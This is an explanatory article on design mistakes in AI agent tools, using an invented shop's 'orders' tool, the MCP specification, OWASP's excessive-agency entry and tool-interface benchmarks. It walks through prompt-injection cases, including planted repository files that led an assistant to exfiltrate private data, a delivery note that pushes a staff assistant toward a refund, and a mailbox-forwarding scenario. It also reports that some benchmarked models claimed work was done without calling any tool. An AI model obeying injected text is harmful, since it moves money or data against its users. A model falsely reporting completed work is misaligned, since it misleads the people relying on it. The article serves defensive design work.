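# Common Failure Modes in AI Agent Tool Design

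## How a tool call works and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps, choosing what to do at each one. The model produces only text, so it needs tools to read a file, change a customer record, send a message or spend money. Tools are functions that developers write and the model can request. For each tool, the model receives a name, a description in ordinary language, and an argument schema, which lists the inputs the function accepts.

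Whoever designs a tool decides what it may do, under whose authority it runs, and who must approve its use first. Five mistakes recur. Developers build one tool that covers every operation on a system. They put reading data and changing it behind the same permission. They write an allowlist of permitted actions but no code to refuse the rest. They ship tools with human approval switched off, and they give the same tool definition to several agents that carry very different risks. A tool with all five faults can still work in a demonstration, because the faults matter only when the model makes a call that should be blocked.

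### A shop's orders tool

Take an online shop, invented for illustration, whose developers have written a single tool for everything to do with orders:

```python
def make_orders_tool(db, require_approval=False):
    # support agent: get and search only
    def orders(action, order_id=None, fields=None):
        # action: get, search, update, refund or delete
        ...
    return orders
```

The `action` argument selects the operation. `get` returns one order, `search` finds orders that match some fields, `update` changes an order, `refund` pays money back and `delete` removes the record. The `db` argument is a connection to the shop's database, under an account that can write to every table, including those unrelated to orders. According to the first comment, the agent that talks to customers should only look things up, but the comment has no effect on what the code does. The `require_approval`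 setting would make the function wait for a person's approval before it changes anything, but it is off unless the importing program turns it on.

Three programs import this tool, and all three accept the default. The first is a public chat agent, the "support agent" in the comment, which answers anyone who opens the shop's website. The second is an assistant for the shop's staff. The third is a batch job that runs unattended every night to clean up stale orders.

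### From definition to action

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to systems built on MCP, calls the protocol the de facto standard. MCP separates the host, the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, from the server, the program that offers tools and carries out the calls. A small agent may skip the protocol and run its tools in its own process. Host and server are then parts of one codebase, but a call goes through the same stages.

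The path begins before any customer has typed a word. The host asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a definition of each. For the shop it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "orders",
  "description": "Look up and manage customer orders.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "action": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["get", "search", "update", "refund", "delete"]
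      },
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "fields": { "type": "object" }
    },
    "required": ["action"]
  }
}
```

The host copies the name, description and schema into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. This listing step is already an enforcement point, a place in the call path where code, not the model, can refuse. If the server leaves a tool off the list and rejects calls to it, the agent cannot use it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, lets a server vary the list by the authorization sent with the request, so that a caller with narrow rights receives only the tools those rights cover, but the list may not vary by connection. The shop's chat agent and staff assistant would therefore have to present different credentials before an MCP server could offer them different tools.

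Now a customer tells the chat agent that order 1187 never arrived and asks for the money back. The model emits a tool name and arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "orders",
  "arguments": {
    "action": "refund",
    "order_id": "1187",
    "fields": { "amount": 240 }
  }
}
```

Nothing has happened to the order yet. The output is only a request that the host has to pass on, so the host is the next enforcement point. Its code can check the tool name and arguments against an allowlist, or hold the call and show it to a person. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Both are marked SHOULD, which in technical standards means they are recommended but not required, as MUST would indicate. The protocol doesn't prescribe a particular way of involving the user, so a host that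 forwards every call immediately can still be called MCP-compatible.

The specification is stricter about what happens once the server receives the call. Servers MUST validate all inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. A check in the server is useful even if the host has one, because it covers every host that connects, including hosts that the server's developers have never seen. But the call contains a name, arguments and perhaps credentials, not the conversation, so the server's code has little basis for distinguishing a refund that the customer deserves from one that somebody has tricked the model into requesting.

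Finally, the function acts on an outside system, here the database. By this point the call has involved two credentials, which developers easily confuse. The caller's credential identifies a user or a host to the server, and the database account identifies the server to the database. The database checks only that account's rights. Since the shop's account can write to every table, the database accepts the refund, and would also accept an instruction to empty the customer table, regardless of what the original caller was entitled to do. If the account could only read the orders table, the refund would fail with an error, no matter what had gone wrong in the model, the host or the function. The outside system's own permissions are therefore the last enforcement point, and the only one that still works when the tool's code has a bug.

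Nothing in the shop's setup stops the refund. All three programs receive the full tool definition, no host has a rule about `action`, the function has a comment where it should have a check, and the account has unrestricted write access.

### What the model reads

Besides the tool definitions, the model's context holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions for the agent), the conversation so far and the results of earlier calls. Shen and colleagues point out that the nested description fields in a tool's schema can carry arbitrary text, which the model also reads.

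The source code is not in the model's context. The note "Support agent: get and search only" is therefore unavailable to the model unless somebody copies it into the description or the agent has another tool that can open the source file. The `require_approval` setting and the database account's permissions are also not visible to the model. The definition above lists `refund` as one of five valid values, so a model that chooses it for the customer with the missing parcel has not broken any rule available to it.

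A developer could move the sentence into the description or the system prompt. The model may well follow it there, but it is still only a request, and OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, advises against relying on it. The foundation's 2026 list groups system prompts and tool schemas under "hidden context", which should never be the sole control for authorization, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP's project.

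The main reason for that advice is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. User messages, web pages, files and tool results all end up in the same context, and MCP enforces no boundary between instructions and data. Shen and colleagues report that in early 2025 attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read such a file through a repository tool, it followed the text and called a second tool, which sent out data from private repositories. The same could happen in the shop. Suppose a customer writes in an order's delivery note that company policy now requires a full refund. Days later, an employee asks the staff assistant to summarise the order. The assistant fetches it with `get`, reads the note, and may then call `refund`.

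It is harder to say how often this happens outside demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's list, though OWASP concedes that it would not make the top ten if ranked by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the low count could also reflect a smaller threat. OWASP's design advice, which does not depend on the count, is to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to limit what the model can do and what its outputs can reach.

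MCP has two further features that can be mistaken for enforcement points. The first is the annotation, a label that a server attaches to a tool. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) describe four yes-or-no hints about risk: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside parties. A tool without annotations counts as the worst case on all four. A host can use the hints to skip confirmation for a read-only tool or to show a warning before a destructive one. But the server's author writes the annotations, and a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Hosts should therefore distrust annotations from untrusted servers, according to the specification. For guarantees, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to an environment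 with limited access.

Elicitation is an MCP request that lets a server ask the user a question through the host. In the July 2026 revision of the specification, the server responds to a tool call with a notice that it needs more input, and the host collects the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached. The shop could use this to ask the user to confirm a refund. The server's code would still have to refuse an unconfirmed refund, and the server would depend on the host to have asked an actual person.

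### Two principles from 1975

Computer scientists were considering where a system should refuse a request long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for machines that many people share, and two of them apply directly to tools.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it by the damage that an accident or error can do, so it applies even when there is no attacker. It fits agents well because a model can call `delete` through a misunderstanding as easily as through an injected instruction.

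Fail-safe defaults means that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it. They argue that this makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If a system refuses by default, a mistake tends to block somebody with a legitimate need, who then complains. If it allows by default, a mistake tends to let through something it should have blocked, and normal use may never reveal it. Suppose the shop's `require_approval` defaulted to `True`. A developer who forgot about the setting would find the nightly job stuck the next morning. If it defaulted to `False`, the job would run without approval, and nothing would alert the developer. When a check cannot run, for example because an approval service is down, engineers call a tool fail-closed if it refuses the call and fail-open if it lets the call proceed.

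### Excessive agency

OWASP calls the general problem excessive agency, which *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, regardless of what made the model malfunction. Because the definition covers any cause, it focuses on the consequences of misbehaviour, which tool developers largely control even though they do not control the model's behaviour.

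The entry gives three root causes. Excessive functionality means the agent's tools can do things the application does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means a tool has more access to an outside system than it needs, as when a tool for reading data connects to a database under an identity that can also insert, update and delete. Excessive autonomy means a high-impact action goes ahead without independent verification or approval.

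A mailbox scenario in the same entry shows how the causes combine. A personal assistant summarises incoming mail through an extension that can also send mail. An attacker's message tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP offers three ways to prevent this: an extension that can only read mail, a read-only login to the mail service, or a rule that the user must send every draft manually. Each addresses a different root cause, and any one would stop this attack. Limiting the rate of outgoing mail would only reduce the damage.

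The 2026 edition moved excessive agency from sixth place to third and kept the same three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On its own site, OWASP (2026) gives the placing in a statement by Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, published with the announcement of the list. Bargury says this is the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. He supports the project and is an executive in the industry that sells products to address these risks. The ranking is decent evidence that practitioners encounter the problem, but it doesn't show what share of deployed tools have it.

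OWASP sorts by cause, while the five mistakes are habits of construction, so the match between them is a matter of judgement:

| Mistake | Root cause | In the shop's tool |
|---|---|---|
| One tool that does everything | Functionality | An agent that needs `get` also receives `refund` and `delete` |
| Reading and writing mixed | Functionality and permissions | Looking up an order uses an account that can write to every table |
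| Allowlist that nothing enforces | Functionality | The comment names two actions and the code runs five |
| Approval off by default | Autonomy | `refund` pays out without asking anybody |
| One definition for agents with different risks | All three | The public chat agent has the same powers as the staff assistant |

The allowlist is the weakest fit. OWASP's nearest example is an extension meant to run one specific shell command that fails to block others. In both that example and the shop, someone had already chosen the right limit, but the check was missing. OWASP's most relevant advice is therefore complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, which means validating every request to an outside system against policy instead of letting the model decide what is allowed. The shared definition is also hard to apply because "excessive" depends on the job. An employee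 who handles complaints may need `refund` every day, and the five actions that suit the staff assistant are far too many for a public chat window.

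## One tool that does everything

The shop's `orders` tool combines five operations, and the model picks one with the `action` argument. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*, call this design the God Tool and summarize it with the signature `do_anything(action, params)`. They list it as one of four recurring mistakes in a catalogue based on fifteen MCP servers, though none of the fifteen had a god tool as its main structure. They encountered the mistake while developing and reviewing code, so the catalogue is evidence that developers make it, but not of how often.

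The name "god tool" probably comes from object-oriented programming, where a "god class" is a class that has taken on so much of a program's work that most of the other code depends on it. God classes are hard to understand and risky to change, and programmers usually split them up. A god tool has the same faults, plus two more because its caller is a language model. The model has to specify a whole operation in the arguments, guided only by a short description. And the people and programs supervising the model mostly rely on the tool's name to tell what the model is doing, but a god tool's name doesn't identify the operation.

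### Three things called a god tool

In the strict sense, a god tool, or monolithic tool, covers many unrelated operations and usually has an argument that selects one. The number of operations is finite. For example, anyone who reads the definition of `orders` can list the five things it does.

An open-ended tool takes a program or a command as its argument. A shell tool runs whatever command line the model writes, a SQL tool runs any query, and a general HTTP tool sends any request to any address. Nobody can list in advance what such a tool will do, because the model can write a different operation in each call.

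IBM's developer documentation page *MCP tools & integration considerations* uses "God-mode tool" for a tool that gives broad write access, or runs code, without constraints. The term describes a tool's power, regardless of how many operations share its name. For example, `write_record(table, values)` performs a single operation, but it is a God-mode tool if it accepts every table in the database. A weather tool whose `action` argument chooses between forecasts, past records and storm alerts is monolithic but nearly harmless. A SQL tool whose database account can read only one table is still open-ended, but it has very little power.

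A developer can fix a monolithic tool by splitting it into several, but this doesn't help with a shell, which has to be confined from outside. A God-mode tool needs narrower permissions, however it is structured.

Giving an agent too many tools is a different problem. IBM calls an agent with a hundred or more loosely described tools "tool soup", and separately lists the "kitchen sink" server, which presents 80 or more tools as soon as a host connects. The model then struggles to choose between nearly identical tools. The obvious fix is to merge tools, but a developer who merges them without a rule for what belongs together ends up with a god tool.

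### What the model must put into the arguments

A model that chooses a tool named `refund_order` only needs to supply an order number and an amount. With `orders`, it has to put the operation, its target and its details into the arguments, and the schema gives little guidance. The only required argument is `action`. `fields` is an object with no stated contents, and its meaning changes with the action. It holds the values to look for in a `search`, the new values to write in an `update`, and the amount to pay in a `refund`.

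Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant which orders are stale, and the model emits these arguments:

```json
{
  "action": "update",
  "fields": { "status": "stale" }
}
```

This call would be a correct lookup if its action were `search` instead of `update`. The schema accepts it because `update` is a listed action and nothing else is required. But the call has no order number, so its effect depends on how the function handles a missing one. If the code leaves the filter out of its database query, the call marks every order in the shop as stale.

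IBM describes this weakness as "anything-in, garbage-out". The tool accepts invalid combinations, and a call can succeed technically while doing the wrong thing. A separate tool for updates can have a schema that rules the mistake out:

```json
{
  "name": "update_order",
  "description": "Change the address or status of one order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
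      "address": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "enum": ["open", "shipped", "stale"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A server that validates its inputs, as MCP requires, now rejects an update without an order number before any code accesses the database. The schema notation can also express conditions, so a developer could keep `orders` and fix the validation by writing separate rules for each action. But that nests five schemas inside one, and the model still has to read them all and tell them apart.

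### Permission, approval and logs

The developers would still lose control over access even if the model got every argument right. An MCP server can leave a tool off the list for callers with limited permissions, but the shop's server has only one tool, `orders`. The public chat agent needs it to look up parcels, and the same tool also lets the agent pay refunds. The developers could give each caller a definition with only the `action` values it is allowed to use, but that amounts to splitting the tool.

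Approval has the same problem. If a host remembers approvals by tool name, an employee who clicks "always allow" for the first order lookup also approves every later deletion. Annotations don't help, because a server attaches one set to the whole tool. To be accurate, the author has to mark `orders` as destructive, and the host may then show a warning before every harmless lookup.

A less obvious problem is that a tool with many functions makes logs harder to interpret. Rodrigues and Vas advise developers to record, for each call, the tool's name, a hash of its input, the time taken, the size of the output and any error code. A hash is a short code from which nobody can recover the original text, so it keeps customers' details out of the log. An entry for a tool called `refund_order` still shows what the call was for, but if a single `orders` tool handles both lookups and deletions, their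 entries have the same name and unreadable hashes, so an investigator can't tell which was which.

A developer could write code that logs the value of `action` and applies a different rule to each value, but that code would work only for this tool. A general-purpose host connects to servers its developers have never seen, and the tool's name is the only field that has the same meaning on all of them. The developers can't know that `action` matters more than `fields`, or that another server uses `op` or `mode` for the same argument.

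### The MCP-GRANITE experiment

Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the reliability problem in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*. They wrote software for nine domains, including smart homes, warehouses, vehicle fleets and healthcare, and four different sets of tools for using it. The sets differed only in their interface; the underlying functions and data were the same.

In the smart-home domain, the finest interface has eight tools (up to ten in other domains), each with one operation, such as `set_device` and `read_sensor`. The next has four tools, grouped by kind of task: checking status, carrying out actions, configuring and analysing. One of them, `set_room_mode`, prepares a whole room in one call. The third has two tools, `smart_home_query` for reading and `smart_home_control` for changing things, and an `action` argument selects the operation. The coarsest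 is a single god tool, `smart_home`.

The 81 scenarios, nine per domain, range from easy ones that take one or two calls to hard ones that take nine or ten. In one, the user asks for the full night security protocol: put the living room in night mode, lock the doors, start the cameras, check the front-door sensor, review recent events, and create a rule that sounds the alarm if a door opens after 11pm. Nine models attempted every scenario three times with each interface, for 8,748 runs. The models have between 268 million and 20.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and all ran on a single workstation.

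The evaluation software compared each run with a reference solution. Task completion is the share of runs that met the scenario's objective. The tool-choice score (F1) combines the share of the model's calls that went to the right tools with the share of the necessary calls it made. Argument accuracy is the share of the reference solution's arguments the model reproduced.

| Tools offered | Task completion | Tool-choice score | Argument accuracy | Runs with no tool call | Runs ending in an error |
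|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 10.2% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 14.6% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 28.2% | 15.8% |

Eight of the nine models had their highest completion rate with four tools. Mistral-Nemo did slightly better with single-operation tools. The god tool had the lowest average completion rate, and the gap between it and the finest-grained interface was statistically significant. In a separate regression that controlled for model size, compression, domain and difficulty, offering four tools instead of eight to ten raised the odds of completing a task by 36%, while offering one lowered them by 22%.

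In more than a quarter of the single-tool runs, the model finished without calling the tool. Paschalides and colleagues report that some models output text stating that the work was done, while others used memorised tool names that did not exist on the server. In the shop, the first failure would be a chat agent telling a customer that a refund is on its way when none has been issued.

In MCP-GRANITE, the tool-choice score is no worse with one tool than with eight to ten, which contradicts the usual explanation that a god tool does harm by making tool selection less accurate. Rodrigues and Vas write that "tool selection accuracy collapses" with such a tool, but they offer no measurement. The models that did call the tool had trouble with its arguments. Splitting the interface in two gave the best tool-choice score but no gain in completion over the finest interface, which again suggests that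 filling in arguments was harder than choosing a tool.

Some of the four-tool interface's gain may come from shorter tasks, so the table doesn't show that four is the right number of tools. In the night security scenario, the reference solution needs eight calls with single-operation tools but only three with the four-tool interface, because tools like `set_room_mode` do several steps at once. The two-tool and one-tool solutions both need five calls in that scenario and both use an `action` argument, so the drop from 0.42 to 0.36 is closer to a pure test of putting everything under one name. Paschalides and colleagues tested each interface for significance only against the finest-grained one, so they didn't test whether that drop is significant.

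The experiment has other limits. The models are small and quantized (compressed by storing each parameter with fewer bits), and two of them ended more than half their runs in errors. Paschalides and colleagues accept that large cloud models can often use tools well without careful interface design. The experiment had 8,748 runs, but its confidence intervals are based on variation among only nine models. The servers were simulations that returned fixed responses. The completion test must also have tolerated some departures from the reference arguments, because completion was well above argument accuracy for every interface. The benchmark did not measure security. It did not count unauthorized changes or include prompt injection, so the case that god tools weaken control still rests on reasoning about how permissions and logs work.

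### The case for merging

MCP-GRANITE is evidence against very fine-grained tools as well as very coarse ones, and practitioners' advice is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* says that a common error is to build tools that merely wrap existing software functions or API endpoints, whether or not the tools suit an agent. (An API is the set of operations a system offers to other programs, and an endpoint is one of those operations.) It suggests replacing `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event` with a single `schedule_event`, which finds a free time and books it. Likewise, one `get_customer_context` can replace three tools that fetch a customer's record, transactions and notes. With the combined tools, the model makes fewer calls, and intermediate results, such as a full list of everyone's appointments, never enter its context.

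`schedule_event` and `orders` both combine several operations. `schedule_event` carries out a fixed sequence of steps that always ends by booking an event, and combining steps like this leaves the model with fewer decisions. `orders` combines five alternatives. The model still has to choose one of them, because combining alternatives only moves the choice from the tool's name to an argument.

*From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) shows how much a model's performance depends on what its tools contain. Bogliolo tested four small local models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on seventeen tasks that an assistant in a film-rental shop might face. The models worked with a sample database through three different sets of tools. With a single `execute_sql` tool, they passed 67% of the checks on their work. With five tools written around the business's own questions, such as `customer_account_summary`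 and `recommend_films`, they passed 94%. With four thin tools that mirror the database tables, they passed 61%.

The check for overdue rentals explains much of the gap. A query must compare the rental date plus the permitted period with today's date, but models writing their own SQL often checked only whether the film was still out. `customer_account_summary` has the correct rule built in, so the model only has to report the answer. The thin tools left all of that reasoning to the model and also prevented it from writing a better query.

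Bogliolo developed the five good tools against the same seventeen tasks he used to score them, with no separate set of unseen tasks. He acknowledges both points, and that frontier models may narrow the gap. The smaller difference between raw SQL and the thin tools is also doubtful because the thin-tool runs had to pass checks on the sequence and arguments of their calls as well as the final answer, while the SQL runs were checked only on the final answer. The scoring is much less likely to explain the large advantage of the business-level tools, though that advantage may well shrink on tasks Bogliolo has not seen.

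Large catalogues also use up context, since a host usually sends the model every tool definition with each request. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) estimates roughly 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per description, so a hundred tools take up about 20,000 tokens before the model has read the user's question.

It is less clear whether the extra choices also confuse the model. Repantis and colleagues ranked 370 tools by relevance to each query, then showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 either the top five or a shorter list that averaged about two. Sonnet 4.6 is a much stronger model than any in MCP-GRANITE. When the correct tool was on the list, the model chose it 87.1% of the time from five and 93.1% of the time from the shorter lists. But the shorter lists left out the correct tool more often, and the queries where they included it were probably easier.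 Across all 120 test queries, the model chose correctly 73.3% of the time with five tools and 71.7% with the shorter lists, a difference of about two queries.

Some developers do try to limit the number of tools. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), an account of how the company designs tools for its coding assistant Claude Code, reports that the assistant has about twenty tools and that the bar for adding another is high, because each gives the model one more option to think about. Yet combining two jobs in one tool failed when the developers wanted the model to ask users questions. They first added a list of questions to an existing tool that presented a finished plan, which confused the model because it had to deliver a plan and ask questions about it in one call. A separate tool for questions worked. The example comes from a single product and includes no figures, but it shows that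 a team reluctant to add tools still decided these two jobs needed separate ones.

### Shells and other open-ended tools

The shell is the strongest example of a useful general tool. A coding assistant with a shell can search files, run tests, compile a program and inspect the output, and it can combine these in ways nobody anticipated. Writing a separate tool for every command would produce a huge catalogue that still had gaps. Anthropic treats one general tool, such as a shell, and fifty specialised ones as real alternatives, and concludes that the choice depends on what the particular model is good at.

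Code also lets a model do several things in one call. *HyperTool* (2026) describes a tool that accepts a block of code. In that code, the model can call other MCP tools and pass results from one to the next without reading each result. With this tool, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 9.93% to 33.33% on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks on real MCP servers. The model was also trained on worked examples in the new format, so the gain can't be credited to the interface alone.

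Open-ended tools are harder to control than monolithic ones. A host that knows about `orders` can check the `action` argument against five known values. But a shell command may be a script whose effect depends on the contents of a file, so a rule that searches the command for forbidden words will miss a lot. Bogliolo notes that a SQL tool remains risky even with a read-only account, because an injected instruction can use it to harvest data in bulk or run queries that exhaust the database. Dependable limits come from outside the tool, through sandboxing and the permissions of the account it uses.

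The code tool in *HyperTool* is a partial exception. It calls the existing tools through their original schemas, so the block of code still contains named operations, which a plain shell doesn't provide. If the program that runs the block applies the usual permission rules to each of these calls, the model gets the convenience of code and the host keeps most of its control.

Bogliolo considers a general SQL tool reasonable when the data is exploratory, the users are expert analysts and little harm can result. An analyst working on a copy of the shop's sales records fits this description, but the shop's public chat agent does not, because it answers the same few questions all day and takes instructions from strangers.

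### What can share a tool

The maxim "one tool, one job" fits this evidence only if "job" means something larger than a single API operation. MCP-GRANITE's single-operation tools and Bogliolo's thin tools were both literal applications of the maxim, and both did poorly. The tools that did well each perform a task a person would recognise, such as summarising a customer's account.

A single task can contain operations that need different permissions, so size alone is not a safe guide. A better rule is to merge steps only if every call to the merged tool would make the same kind of change to the outside world, or no change, and anyone entitled to make one call would be entitled to make all of them. Hosts, users and investigators can then learn what they need to know from the tool's name.

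`schedule_event` can reasonably combine reading calendars with writing to one, because every call books an event and somebody who may book a meeting with colleagues may normally see when they are free. An agent that should see calendars but not book anything needs a separate read-only tool. IBM recommends merging `create_invoice_v1`, `create_invoice_v2` and `create_invoice_draft` into one tool with parameters. The first two belong together because they differ only in version. The draft tool belongs with them only if the people who may write a draft may also issue the invoice, and many accounts departments don't allow that.

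Bhayani (2026), in *Design Multi-Context Processing Tools as Capabilities, Not Endpoints*, objects to mapping a seven-operation user API onto seven tools and recommends a single `manage_user` tool that handles creation, updates and permissions. His concern about context is fair, but correcting a phone number and granting somebody administrator rights are very different powers, and a host that offers `manage_user` has no simple way to allow one without the other. At 200 tokens per description, seven tools take about 1,400 tokens. Merging them saves at most 1,200, and in practice less, because the merged description has to explain all seven operations. Keeping permissions in a separate tool would use about 200 more tokens than merging everything, a small increase that would let the host withhold that tool.

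Salesforce's *Best Practices* groups tools by their effect on records, which is closer to the right division. The company, which sells customer-management software, supplies separate ready-made servers for reading records, for creating and updating them, and for deleting them, along with one that does everything. Developers can limit an agent by choosing a server, without writing code. Grouping by effect is not enough to decide what an agent may do, since changing a delivery address and changing a credit limit are both updates. A tool set may therefore need to separate operations that are technically similar.

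Under the rule, the shop's `get` and `search` actions can share one tool, because both only read orders and any agent allowed to do one is allowed to do the other. `update`, `refund` and `delete` each need their own tool. The shop then has four tools instead of one, which adds perhaps 600 tokens to each request.

The rule limits how far developers should merge tools, but it doesn't require them to reach that limit. MCP-GRANITE's two-tool interface separates reading from changing, and agents completed no more tasks with it than with the most finely divided interface. No experiment has tested the rule itself. The closest is MCP-GRANITE's four-tool interface, which groups tools roughly by kind of effect, but Paschalides and colleagues did not design it around permissions. One of its tools, `manage_automation`, keeps an `action` argument, so such an argument need not be a problem when the actions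 it selects among are closely related.

Merged tools can also cause trouble when the original tools remain available. *CIPO* (2026), a method for training agents to choose between single actions and longer ready-made procedures, reports that unrestricted merging can produce many similar candidate procedures, which makes the choice ambiguous. It also reports that whether a single action or a longer procedure works better depends on the state of the task. A developer who adds `get_customer_context` should therefore usually remove the three tools it replaces, keeping one only if some task needs the smaller step.

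### Why developers keep building them

Developers build tools this way largely because the design works well in ordinary software. Programs often reach a large system through a single entry point, called a facade or an API gateway, that passes each request to the right internal function. Paschalides and colleagues point out that MCP-GRANITE's single tool follows the same pattern. It works in ordinary software because a programmer reads the documentation once and writes a call that stays correct, whereas a language model has to construct the call again every time.

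Wrapping an existing API gives the agent a tool with the same structure as the API. If a system has one general operation for creating records, the quickest tool to build is `odata_create(entity_set, payload)`, which IBM gives as an example of a "glorified API wrapper". IBM recommends `create_purchase_order(vendor_id, items, delivery_date)` instead. Developers can still keep the general operation as internal code that the agent never sees and build the business-level tools on top of it.

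Limits on tool count also encourage developers to merge tools. Workato, which sells integration software, recommends five to eight tools per server in *MCP server design* and considers eight to twelve reasonable. Such limits address a real problem, but a developer with fourteen tools can comply by folding ten of them into one with an `action` argument, which leaves the model with the same number of operations. The evidence for any particular number is also thin. Rodrigues and Vas published an analysis of tool count against accuracy, then withdrew it in October 2026 because they could not trace the figures to production records.

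Prototyping explains much of the rest. Bogliolo observes that the fastest way to connect a database to an agent is to wrap the connection in a single query tool. This requires no thought about the business, and the tool can handle any question that comes up in a demonstration. Once a general tool exists, extending it is easier than adding another. Anthropic's developers put questions into their planning tool because that was the easiest change to implement. In the shop, `orders` may well have begun with only `get` and `search`. Whoever later added `refund` only had to extend a list in the code, and every agent that already had permission to use `orders` could then pay out money.

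## Tools that mix reading and writing

A tool is faulty if it puts operations that only retrieve data behind the same permission as operations that change something. God tools usually have this flaw, but small tools can have it too. If the shop's `orders` tool had only two actions, `get` and `refund`, any agent that could look up a parcel could also issue a refund, and a host that decides which calls to allow by tool name would have to treat both alike. The remedy is a read/write split, in which reading and changing are separate tools with separate permissions.

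### Command-query separation and CQRS

Programmers separated reading from writing long before anyone built agents. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, named the practice command-query separation in his book *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. Fowler (2005) explains in *Command Query Separation* that a query returns a result without changing the system's observable state, while a command changes the state and returns nothing. He values the separation because programmers can add queries anywhere and reorder them with much more confidence, and only need to be careful with commands.

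The word "observable" leaves room for judgement. A query may cache its result to answer faster next time without changing anything a caller would notice. Fowler says this is why a programming language can't detect state-changing methods automatically, and programmers would have to mark them. The only such marking he had come across was `const` in C++. MCP's read-only annotation is similar, but nothing in MCP checks it against the code, whereas a C++ compiler rejects many violations of `const`.

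Half of Meyer's rule, that commands must not return anything, doesn't suit agents. An agent that pays a refund needs to know whether the payment went through, and one that creates an order needs the new order's number. Even in ordinary code, Fowler breaks the rule to keep `pop`, which removes the top item from a stack and returns it. The ploeh blog post *CQS versus server generated IDs* (2014) deals with the order-number problem and does not recommend the principle for all code. Tools that write can return whatever the agent needs. For tools, the important half of the rule is that reads must not change anything.

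Command Query Responsibility Segregation (CQRS) extends the idea from single methods to whole systems. In *CQRS*, Fowler (2011) says he first heard about the pattern from Greg Young. A CQRS system uses one model of its data for updates and another for reading, often in separate processes and sometimes with separate databases. Fowler warns that most cases he had seen went badly because the pattern added so much complexity. Separate read and write tools can share one data model and one database, so his warning is no reason to avoid splitting them.

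### What a host can do with the split

In a hypothetical morning, the shop's staff assistant makes 100 tool calls, of which 92 read and 8 write. The staff want to approve anything that changes an order. If one tool handles everything and the host uses tool names to decide which calls need approval, it must either prompt for all 100 calls, including the 92 lookups, or let the eight writes through without approval. With separate tools for reading and writing, the host prompts only for the eight writes. At ten seconds per prompt, employees spend 80 seconds on approvals instead of nearly 17 minutes.

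The saving equals the number of reads, so it shrinks as an agent writes more. If 60 of the 100 calls were writes, the split tool would still produce 60 prompts. The true proportion varies and is poorly known. Microsoft's *Command and Query Responsibility Segregation (CQRS) Pattern* notes that databases for reading typically carry a much higher load than databases for writing, but it concerns ordinary business software. For agents, Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by what they do. Of these, 50.6% only access data, 13.4% analyse it, and 36.0% act on something outside. Weighted by downloads, the share that act rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads measure installations rather than calls, and a coding agent may well read twenty files for every one it edits. Still, developers shouldn't assume that writes are rare without counting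 them in their own logs.

*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a company's coding agent with an approval mode in which the agent reads files freely, but a developer must confirm each edit and shell command. The company reasoned that confirming every file read would cause "prohibitive friction". The agent's shell tool still handles both reading and writing, so even a command that only lists a folder's contents needs a developer's confirmation.

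The split also helps when a connection drops mid-call. The host can safely repeat an order lookup, but repeating a refund may pay the customer twice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent's software that pays an invoice, receives no acknowledgment, and pays it again. A general-purpose host given only the name `orders` can't determine which calls are safe to repeat or which need a full log entry.

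### Three levels

A tool that reads and a tool that writes need separate handlers and credentials as well as separate names. The handler is the function on the server that runs when a call arrives, and it uses the credential to reach the outside system.

| Level | What the split requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reading and writing have different names | The host can't approve or withhold them separately |
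| Handler | The reading function contains no route to a change | A call to the reading tool can write |
| Credential | The reading function uses an account that can't write | A bug in the reading function can write |

Suppose the shop's developers add this tool and call it the reading half:

```python
db = connect("shop_admin")   # may write to every table

def query_orders(sql):
    return db.execute(sql)
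```

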